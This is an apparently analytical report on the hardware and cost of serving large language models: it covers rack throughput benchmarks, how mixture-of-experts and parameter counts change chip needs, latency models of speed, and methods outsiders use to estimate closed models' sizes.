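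SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that the best GB200 run, from April 2026, reached 12,587 tokens per second per chip, equivalent to about 101,000 output tokens per second for a rack. This is a quarter of Epoch AI's corrected estimate for the same request lengths. The run did not use speculative decoding, which might have raised the rack's output to between 160,000 and 200,000 tokens per second, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the gain. The rest of the gap could be due to the smaller groups of chips, immature software, or an estimate that is too high. A careful planner would treat 100,000 output tokens per second as demonstrated and 400,000 as what a well-tuned rack might achieve.

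A rack's output also depends heavily on how fast each user needs the answer. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* interpolates between runs to compare racks at equal user speeds. When each user gets 64 tokens per second, a GB200 rack produces about 72,000 tokens per second. Its output falls to 12,000 at 103 tokens per second per user and to 6,000 at 141, less than a tenth of its output at 64.

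The published figures do not all agree. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, lists a GB200 chip at 4,594 tokens per second when each user gets 50 tokens per second, equivalent to 37,000 output tokens per second for a rack. That is about half the other page's figure at 64 tokens per second per user, although a slower speed for each user should allow more total output. The pages may draw on different runs or software. A factor of two is within the uncertainty of these measurements.

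The choice of number format can make a similar difference. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* shows the same B200 chips peaking at about 3,900 tokens per second with weights in Nvidia's own 4-bit format and about 1,800 with 4-bit integers. Both versions need about the same memory, but the chips have circuits that calculate directly in Nvidia's format. Epoch AI's estimate uses the speed of those circuits, so it applies to a model converted to a suitable format.

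MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results, gives higher numbers. Its largest language-model test uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025 with about 700 billion parameters. The test counts only output tokens, and its problems typically have short prompts and long answers, so the racks spend far less of their time on prefill than in Epoch AI's case. The table uses the September 2026 results in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*.

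| Rack | No time limit | At most 80 ms per token | At most 15 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 523,000 | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| GB300 | 676,000 | 507,000 | 260,000 |
| Vera Rubin (preview) | 1,183,000 | 1,176,000 | 653,000 |

For GB200 and GB300, the figures in the first two columns are results from four racks working together, divided by four. Dividing by four should be fair, since NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports 99% scaling efficiency for the four GB300 racks. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists 673,936 tokens per second for a single GB300 rack in the previous round, almost the same as the GB300 figure obtained this way.

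These results fit the idea that arithmetic speed limits output when batches are large, while bandwidth limits it when answers must be fast. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack but the same bandwidth. It produces 29% more tokens when there is no time limit, but only 8% more under the 15-millisecond limit, which requires small batches. The Vera Rubin rack has more than twice the bandwidth of a GB300 rack and produces 2.5 times as many tokens under the strictest limit.

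Software has also raised the speed of existing chips. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported 4,024 tokens per second per GB200 chip on the same test without a time limit, or about 290,000 per rack. A year later, the figure was 80% higher on the same type of hardware. Throughput on new models rises even faster at first. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days, after developers rewrote the code for attention and the experts. A benchmark taken soon after a model's release can therefore greatly understate what the hardware can do.

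Claims about the newest racks also need care because they use different measures. On DeepSeek-R1 with no time limit, a Vera Rubin rack produces 2.3 times as many tokens as a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report a gain of 5.4 times for the same two racks and model, but per megawatt and from engineering samples. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, announces a gain of more than ten times over the previous generation, but per watt and for agents. These figures don't contradict each other, but only the first compares how many tokens each rack produces.

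Results for agents are especially easy to misread. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens per second per GB300 chip on AgentX, more than the 5,601 for the much smaller K2.6 on ordinary requests. Kimi K3 is not the faster model, but its total appears to include old input that the system can take from a cache. Such input accounts for almost all the tokens in an AgentX session.

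### Why bigger machines are cheaper per token

Eight GB200 chips have enough memory for K2.6, but the cheapest way to serve it uses many more. DeepSeek showed why in early 2025, when it published an account of the system behind its chatbot and paid service. The system used H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. At 8 bits, DeepSeek's models would fit on two servers with eight chips each, but it ran decode on units of 18 servers, or 144 chips, and prefill on separate units of four servers.

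Each layer of DeepSeek's model has 256 experts, and every token uses eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. On 16 chips, each chip would hold 16 experts per layer and have to read nearly all of them at each step. On 144 chips, with spare copies of the busiest experts, each chip holds only two per layer. That leaves more memory for KV caches and more bandwidth to read them.

The larger unit also lets each expert process more tokens each time its weights are read. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens per second per decode server, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies about 88 requests per chip. A 144-chip unit therefore handles about 12,700 requests at once, and each copy of an expert processes about 350 tokens per step. An H100 needs roughly 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. With the same number of requests per chip, each expert in a 16-chip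 system would process only 44 tokens per step, and the chips would spend most of each step loading weights.

DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers to produce 168 billion output tokens on the day it described. Counting the prefill servers, that is about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, or 77,000 for every 72 chips. That is surprisingly close to the 101,000 that SemiAnalysis measured on much newer GB200 chips, but DeepSeek's workload was easier. Its requests had fewer than four input tokens for each output token, and more than half of the input tokens came from caches.

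Nvidia's racks apply the same principle with faster links. K2.5 has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, and the chips must exchange data twice per layer, about 120 times for every token. Inside a rack, each chip can exchange 1.8 TB per second with the others. Ordinary B200 servers have similar chips, but data leaving an eight-chip server moves about 36 times more slowly. When SemiAnalysis tested both systems in March and April 2026, B200 throughput peaked at 64 simultaneous requests, while GB200 throughput kept rising up to about 2,000 requests and reached 3.1 times as much per chip.

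The rack's advantage disappears when users want very fast answers. At 64 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost of Kimi K2.5 and its successors at 6 cents per million tokens on a GB200 rack and 13 cents on B200 servers. At 103 tokens per second, the cost is 33 cents on the rack and 30 cents on the servers. Faster answers require smaller batches, which contain too few tokens to keep many separate experts busy. Software can also cancel the advantage. On AgentX, SemiAnalysis found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the corresponding racks at running MiniMax M3 because the program that distributes requests around the rack was too slow.

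## How do the requirements change as the parameter count grows?

Most of the throughput figures so far come from models of about a trillion parameters. A dense model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as many chips, provided that precision, text length, batch size and speed stay the same. Doubling the parameter count doubles the memory for the weights, the data the chips read at each step and the arithmetic per token. With twice as many chips, each chip holds, reads and calculates about as much as before, so a step takes about as long.

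The guess fails for mixture-of-experts models because a developer can add experts without using more of them per token. The table compares the two kinds of growth, on the assumption that experts make up nearly all of the second model.

| Requirement | Dense model, twice the parameters | Mixture-of-experts model, twice the experts, same active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | × 2 | × 2 |
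| Arithmetic on the weights, per token | × 2 | × 1 |
| Weights read per step, one request | × 2 | × 1 |
| Weights read per step, large batch | × 2 | × 2 |
| KV cache per token | about × 1.2 | × 1 |

The factor of 1.2 holds if the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in some well-known dense models, and each layer's cache stays the same size. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) points out that total and active parameter counts together do not fully describe a mixture-of-experts model. Two models with the same counts can have different numbers of layers, and so different cache sizes.

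A model's active parameter count can be a misleading guide to the hardware it needs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test of two Alibaba models, the dense Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. The second model does less arithmetic per token, yet it used roughly 70 GB of memory, compared with 17 GB for the dense model, and produced 4,618 tokens per second, compared with 12,767. It solved 240 of 256 school maths problems, three more than the dense model. The two models differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

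### How many weights a batch touches

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of B requests will use:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − chosen experts ÷ all experts)^B

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token in each layer, so a given expert has a 31 in 32 chance of not being used for any one token. The chance that it goes unused for the entire batch falls quickly as the batch grows.

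| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

The formula assumes that the router selects each token's experts at random and independently. Real routers select some experts more often than others, which lowers the share somewhat, and DeepSeek-V3 also has an expert that every token uses. But a public service with hundreds of requests in each batch will still read almost the whole model at every step, so its reading time grows with total parameters, while for one person with a private copy it grows with active parameters.

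Busy services also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an open mixture-of-experts model, finds that reading expert weights is often the main bottleneck when answers must be fast, and that this traffic is the main bottleneck when the aim is total output. The model shrinks the list of numbers that represents a token before sending it to the experts, which lets it have more experts, and use more of them per token, at roughly the same running cost.

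### Long texts can make the larger model cheaper

The KV cache grows much more slowly than the model. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, is about 17 times the size of Mistral 7B, which also uses grouped-query attention, but its cache takes up around 360 kB per token, less than three times as much as Mistral 7B's. A change in attention design can even shrink the cache as the model grows, as it did between Kimi K2.6 and K3.

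At long context lengths, the chips can read more data from the cache than from the weights. With 100,000 tokens of context, each request to Mistral Large 2 has a 36 GB cache, and the chips read all of it for every token they write. The weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits, so cache reads exceed weight reads once the batch has more than about seven requests. A bigger batch doesn't reduce the cache reads per token, because each request has its own cache. Ege Erdil calculates in his Epoch AI paper that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens when an H100 rents for $2 per hour.

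DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2, but its latent attention needs only about 60 kB of memory per token. The same calculation gives a cost of about $1 per million tokens, so Erdil expects the larger model to be around six times cheaper for slow service at this context length. However, the extra arithmetic that latent attention requires can become the bottleneck at lengths as short as ten thousand tokens.

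### Machines come in fixed sizes

Hardware needs also grow in jumps. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits just fits in one H100 server. A model 20% larger would take about 670 GB and need a second server, doubling the hardware. Either model would fit in one GB200 rack.

Spreading a model across servers also increases the time per token, because the links between servers are slow. Erdil finds that halving a model's precision usually cuts the time per token by only around 20%, but can cut it by much more if the model then fits on a single chip or in a single server.

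Kimi K3 seems to be just past such a boundary, since its 1.56 TB of weights slightly exceed the 1.54 TB maximum memory of a server with eight B200 chips. On coding-agent sessions, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts a GB300 rack at 10,183 tokens per second per chip, with each user getting 148 tokens per second, and B200 servers at 1,687 per chip, a sixfold difference. When SemiAnalysis tested the trillion-parameter Kimi models, which fit in one B200 server, the GB200 rack's lead was only 2.4-fold at moderate speeds. The GB300 is a newer chip and the workloads differ, so not all of the change comes from model size.

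Extra memory can help even when a model already fits. A GB300 chip has about 50% more memory than a GB200 chip. SemiAnalysis reports that the extra memory made it possible to divide up DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in a way that does not fit on GB200 chips. Throughput rose by up to 2.83 times, more than the difference in either memory or arithmetic speed would suggest.

### Splitting a model to make it faster

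Besides adding chips to keep pace with a growing model, an operator can spread the same model over more chips to make it answer faster, since each chip then has fewer weights to read. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, observed that operators can divide the main calculation along three dimensions, so that eight times as many chips have to move only twice as much data in total. If the amount of data moved were the only limit, an operator could run any model four times as fast for twice the cost per token, and could repeat this indefinitely. Erdil built a model of speed and cost partly to explain why no operator does this.

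The model has four constraints: the time for arithmetic, the time to read memory, the time to send data between chips, and latency, which is the delay before any operation starts, regardless of its size. Latency is the decisive constraint. When several chips share one weight matrix, each calculates only part of every sum, so they have to exchange their partial results and add them up. In an ordinary dense model, this happens four times per layer, and no chip can start on the next matrix until the exchange is over.

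In the simplest version of the model, chips pass results around a ring and each hop from one chip to the next takes a millionth of a second. The most efficient way to cut up a grid is along both its length and its width, so with n chips each exchange involves about √n of them, and takes 2(√n − 1) hops. The time for one token is then:

time per token = 4 × layers × 2(√n − 1) × hop time + weight bytes ÷ (n × bandwidth)

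The formula has no term for arithmetic because Erdil chooses the batch size so that arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights, and the two overlap. The next table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a dense 80-layer model from Meta, at 16 bits on H100 chips. The row for 26 chips is Erdil's own optimum, and the other rows are original calculations.

| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second, each user |
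|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 12.3 ms | 82 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes the model slower. Every model runs fastest on a certain number of chips, and that number is higher for larger models. For PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a top speed of 86 tokens per second on 79 chips.

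### Where the square root and the cube root come from

Choosing the best number of chips and putting it back into the formula gives, for large models, approximately:

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (4 × layers × hop time)^(2/3) × (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3)

The time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens it by about 20%. With the number of chips that minimizes the time per token, the chips spend about twice as long exchanging results as reading weights. Faster memory speeds up only the reading, which is about a third of the total time.

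The parameter count affects the time per token directly, through the weight bytes, and indirectly, through the number of layers, since larger models are usually deeper. In a family of dense models that researchers at DeepMind trained in 2022, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the parameter count. The time per token grows as the one-third power of the weight bytes and the two-thirds power of the number of layers, so with that scaling it grows as the square root of the parameter count (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). A dense model four times as large therefore runs at best half as fast.

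Both rules fit the data that Erdil cites. Google's fastest times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling the first time by the square root of the parameter count gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Llama 3 8B ran at about 400 tokens per second at the fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024. The same rule gives 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model, close to what leading providers offered. Groq's chips have up to 80 TB per second of bandwidth each, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Groq was two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia provider.

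This is decent evidence, but it covers few models, and the match with the square root is partly luck. The formula gives 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 234 for Llama 3 70B, a ratio of 4.1, while square-root scaling would give 3. Llama 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as the 8B model, more than the fourth-root rule implies. Erdil cautions against overstating the agreement, because the simple formula omits several effects that seem to cancel out.

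The rules hold only for dense models, for texts short enough that attention is negligible, and when operators choose the number of chips that maximizes speed. They also assume that links can carry the data without delay. According to Epoch AI, data volume starts to matter more than latency at around 500 requests per chip for a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers, far more than a fast service would put on one chip. But the simple formula implies that top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest service, which is much too low. In one test by SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Erdil attributes most of the difference to data traffic, which grows with the batch and pushes fast services towards batches too small to use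 the hardware well.

Erdil's full model includes that traffic, along with attention, experts and more realistic delays. On an H100 server, each exchange takes 6.8 microseconds to start, however little data is sent, and each calculation takes another 4. With four of each per layer, a 60-layer model has 2.6 milliseconds of delay per token, not counting the time to read the weights. That would account for about half of the fixed 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found when it fitted its later estimate to benchmarks. Newer chips do little to reduce such delays. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while the delay in fetching any one piece of data has not improved.

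The full model's estimates for a mixture-of-experts model depend on who is using it. The table shows its estimates for three models at 8 bits on H100 chips, with speculative decoding. The second and third columns are for one request at the highest possible speed, and the last two are for a commercial service that balances speed against price.

| Model | Top speed, tokens per second | Chips for top speed | Commercial speed, tokens per second | Commercial cost per million tokens |
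|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, yet it is faster for a single request because the chips read only its 37 billion active parameters. In commercial service, it costs four times as much as Llama 3 70B at a similar speed. Each batch there contains an estimated 247 requests, which together use practically every expert, so the chips must read nearly all the parameters.

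### From 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters

The following calculation is original to this report. It starts with a model like Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters at 4 bits and 32 billion of them active. It then multiplies the total and active parameter counts by ten and keeps the model on one GB200 rack. The bandwidth, 30% efficiency and 5-millisecond delay are Epoch AI's figures.

| | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
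|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 TB | 5 TB |
| Share of the rack's memory | 4% | 37% |
| Arithmetic on the weights, per token | 64 billion FLOP | 640 billion FLOP |
| Time to read all weights at full bandwidth | 0.87 ms | 8.7 ms |
| The same at 30% efficiency | 2.9 ms | 29 ms |
| With the 5 ms delay | 7.9 ms | 34 ms |
| Tokens per second, each user, without speculative decoding | 127 | 29 |

The larger model still leaves more than 8 TB of memory free, but it runs too slowly. The rack generates 29 tokens per second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the least users will accept. The real figure would be a little lower, because the caches of a thousand requests would add two or three milliseconds to each step, and a deeper model would have more exchanges between chips, which would lengthen the fixed delay.

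The speed falls by a factor of 4.3, not 10, because the fixed delay makes up most of the smaller model's time and little of the larger one's. The square-root rule, which would give 3.2, does not apply here, partly because Erdil's operator would add chips for a larger model, whereas the number of chips here is fixed at 72.

An operator can recover the speed in several ways. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding triple the output per step, which would bring each user to nearly 90 tokens per second. A Vera Rubin rack reads memory 2.4 times as fast, which would give about 59 tokens per second without speculative decoding if its efficiency were also 30%. Dividing the weights between two GB200 racks would halve the reading time, but some traffic would then have to use the slower links between racks.

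Total output falls by a larger factor than each user's speed. The rack has to do ten times as much arithmetic on the weights for every token, including prompt tokens. Attention, which makes up nearly half of the smaller model's arithmetic at 8,000 input tokens, would grow by less than ten times. If Epoch AI's corrected estimate of 400,000 output tokens per second for the smaller model is right, the larger one would produce 40,000 to 70,000 per second. Serving the same users would then take six to ten racks instead of one, although a single rack has enough memory to hold two copies of the larger model.

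A single user with the rack to themselves would barely notice the difference. With one request in the batch, the chips would read only the 320 billion active parameters, or 160 GB, which would take about 1 millisecond at 30% efficiency. The fixed delay would account for most of the time per token, and the speed would be close to 170 tokens per second.

### What measurements of real models show

InferenceX has tested open models of several sizes on the same chips with the same requests, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The next table gives the combined input and output tokens per second for each B200 chip, at 4 bits. The results come from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, except the faster gpt-oss results, which come from one of its chip comparisons.

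| Tokens per second, each user | gpt-oss-120b (120 billion) | Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44,489 | 3,449 | 1,599 |
| 75 | – | 2,265 | 2,742 |
| 100 | 36,090 (at 90) | 1,510 | 1,905 |
| 150 | 24,876 (at 143) | 485 | 702 |
| 200 | 17,465 (at 197) | – | 208 |

At 50 tokens per second for each user, gpt-oss-120b produces 13 times as many tokens as K2.6. K2.6 has about eight times as many total parameters and six times as many active ones (32 billion to 5.1 billion), so throughput differs by more than either parameter count. Since the chips cost the same to rent, the cost per token differs by a similar factor to throughput. SemiAnalysis puts it at about 1 cent per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 14 cents for K2.6.

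The disadvantage of a larger model also grows with the speed users want. Interpolating between the K2.6 results gives a gap of roughly 20 times at 90 tokens per second and 40 times at 143. One would expect this if reading time and fixed delays set a ceiling on speed. At 150 tokens per second, the larger model is close to its ceiling and can serve only small batches, while the smaller one is further below its own.

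DeepSeek V4 Pro does not fit the pattern. It is 60% larger than K2.6 and produces less than half as much at 50 tokens per second, but it produces more than K2.6 at every higher speed in the table. Hardware limits don't explain its low output at 50 tokens per second, which should be at least the 2,742 it reaches at 75. The lower figure comes from different software, which apparently nobody had tuned as well for this model. In this case, the choice of software affected throughput more than 600 billion extra parameters did.

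Results from MLPerf, the industry benchmark, also cover a dense model. The figures are output tokens per second per chip on GB300 racks with no time limit, taken from NVIDIA's account of the April 2026 round. The gpt-oss figure is the total for a full rack, which Nebius also lists, divided by its 72 chips.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
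| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | 14,530 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 9,821 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 271 |

Output falls as active parameters rise, and total parameters predict it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 is the largest of the three models, yet it produces 36 times as many tokens as the dense Llama. Active parameters account for only a factor of 11. The tests also use different prompts, and engineers have put more work into DeepSeek-R1, whose result rose 68% in six months on the same type of rack while Llama's rose 21%. The small lead of gpt-oss-120b over DeepSeek-R1 may also reflect tuning. The gpt-oss-120b result was slightly higher with a time limit than without one, which would not happen if both results had reached the hardware's limit.

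The two largest open models on GB200 racks, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, differ far more in throughput than in size. K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as V4 Pro. At 100 tokens per second for each user, K3 reaches 2,273 tokens per second per chip and V4 Pro reaches 65,387, or 29 times as many. The ratio is 18 at 75 tokens per second for each user and 15 at 150. These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, which both use recorded coding sessions.

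Timing is one likely reason. The K3 runs date from August 2026, within a month of its release, while the V4 Pro runs continued until October, six months after they began. Attention design may be another, since these sessions rely heavily on stored caches. 4o4-ai, a website summarising an NVIDIA post, says V4's attention needs 90% less cache memory than DeepSeek's previous version. If that version's cache was about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, V4 needs around 6 kB per token, roughly a fifth of what K3 needs. Estimating the relative sizes of these two models from their speeds would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of about ten.

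## How large are the leading models, and how do outsiders estimate it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their best models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose size the company withheld, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 models, says the leading labs have generally kept their architectures secret since about 2023. The main Chinese developers and the French company Mistral publish sizes because they release the weights of their large models for anyone to download.

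| Model | Developer | Weights available from | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
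| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |

K3's parameter counts come from Moonshot's model card, Qwen's from DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and DeepSeek's from Willison's *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models*. Mistral's come from Franzen's (2026) *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, and K2's from Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. A few American developers also release large models. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Open has 816 billion.

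Outsiders can misjudge a model's active parameter count even when its total is published. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. The estimate probably came from the share of experts K3 uses for each token, since 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion total parameters is exactly 50 billion. The true count is 104 billion, because K3 also uses its attention layers, two shared experts and some other parts for every token.

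### Working back from output speed

A machine can't finish a decode step faster than it can read the weights, so a model's speed says something about its size. If one knows the machine, the calculation is:

weight bytes = (time per step − fixed delay) × rated bandwidth × efficiency − cache bytes read

Qwen3.8-Max is a good test because its size is public. DeepLearning.AI lists its output speed as 77.6 tokens per second, or 12.9 milliseconds per token. The table shows what size an outsider might infer from that speed alone, assuming the model runs on one GB200 rack. The estimates are this report's own calculations. The 30% efficiency and the 5-millisecond delay are corrections that Epoch AI fitted to benchmarks, and the cache sizes are those of Kimi K2.6.

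| Assumptions | Weights read per step | Size if stored at 8 bits | Size if stored at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated bandwidth, no delay | 7.4 TB | 7.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 30% efficiency, 5 ms delay | 1.4 TB | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| 30%, 5 ms, speculative decoding with two tokens per step | 3.6 TB | 3.6 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 30%, 5 ms, batch of 1,000 requests with 8,000 tokens each | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
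| 30%, 5 ms, batch of 1,000 requests with 32,000 tokens each | 0.24 TB | 0.24 trillion | 0.5 trillion |

The true figure is 2.4 trillion. Two of the 4-bit estimates are close, but an outsider could not tell which row to trust. Even without the first row, which no real machine achieves, the estimates differ by a factor of 30.

Speculative decoding more than doubles the estimate because each step can take twice as long and the fixed delay occurs only once per step. A large batch lowers the estimate because the rack spends part of each step reading caches. A very small batch uses only some of the experts, so the estimate falls between the active and total parameter counts. If the service used eight chips of the same kind instead of 72, every estimate that ignores caches would shrink to a ninth.

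Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these problems, since the company probably runs both on similar machines with similar software. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) compares GPT-4o with its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI was then serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, and GPT-4 Turbo at about 55 at most. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of the original GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of the original GPT-4, or 200 billion parameters. Erdil allowed for an error of a factor of two. The estimate also depends on Erdil's assumption that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

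### What prices reveal

Erdil also used prices to estimate model size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. A smaller model costs less to run, so the price cuts suggest that the models got smaller. The cuts could also reflect better software, newer chips or a lower profit margin.

The assumed profit margin matters most when other evidence is weak, as it was for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $15 per million output tokens and ran at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil calculated that a very well-tuned system might have served even the original GPT-4 at that price and speed without losing money. Erdil guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, mainly by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost, and partly because the model barely slowed down at 100,000 tokens of context.

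One model can also have several prices. Some coding services sell a fast mode that delivers tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, as Dwarkesh Patel mentioned when introducing Reiner Pope's lecture. A size estimate proportional to price would be six times as large for the fast mode, even though the model is the same. Pricing policies also differ between companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models for requests above 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. It warns that prices do not necessarily reflect the cost of running the model.

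Pope used a similar price rise to estimate the size of a KV cache. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope assumed that this is roughly the length at which reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic, and that a chip does about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one unit of data. This gives:

cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × 200,000)

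If we guess that Gemini has 100 billion active parameters, its cache takes about 1.7 kB per token, which Pope called plausible, if a little small. But we can estimate only the ratio of active parameters to cache size from the price. If Gemini's cache were 28 kB per token, the same as Kimi K3's, the same formula would give 1.7 trillion active parameters.

### Estimates from training compute

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Outsiders who know the total compute and the number of tokens can therefore estimate the active parameter count by dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens.

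Companies that keep a model's size secret usually also keep the number of training tokens secret, so outsiders have to assume a number. They often start with the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this rule, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter greatly overestimates the size of Mistral Large 4. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, an assumed but typical figure, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the rule, that much compute would produce a model with about 420 billion active parameters, but Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion. Halving the assumed efficiency lowers the estimate only to about 290 billion, because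 the parameter count grows with the square root of the compute. The rule fails here because it comes from dense models and because developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Estimating the total parameter count from the active count requires another assumption, the ratio between them. In the open models listed above, the total is 20 to 33 times the active count, but closed models may fall outside that range. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, describes OpenAI's models as sparser than Anthropic's, meaning that they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. Two models with the same active count could therefore differ severalfold in the memory they need.

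### Leaks and executives' remarks

The most direct evidence comes from people who know a model's size. Elon Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5, then in training at xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. This implies that the two older models have 3 trillion each. However, Musk was speaking to investors about an unfinished product, and he gave no active parameter count in the reported remarks.

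Press reports about unreleased models are also weak evidence of size, because a developer can change a design before release, or train several sizes and sell a smaller one. For example, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) repeats a report that the Chinese company MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

Thompson's table includes estimates for models whose developers disclose nothing. Thompson lists a few estimates that developers later confirmed, but that list doesn't show how often the others were wrong.

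### Measuring how much a model knows

Researchers have recently tried to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened. Experiments suggest that models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall a larger number of obscure facts probably has more parameters.

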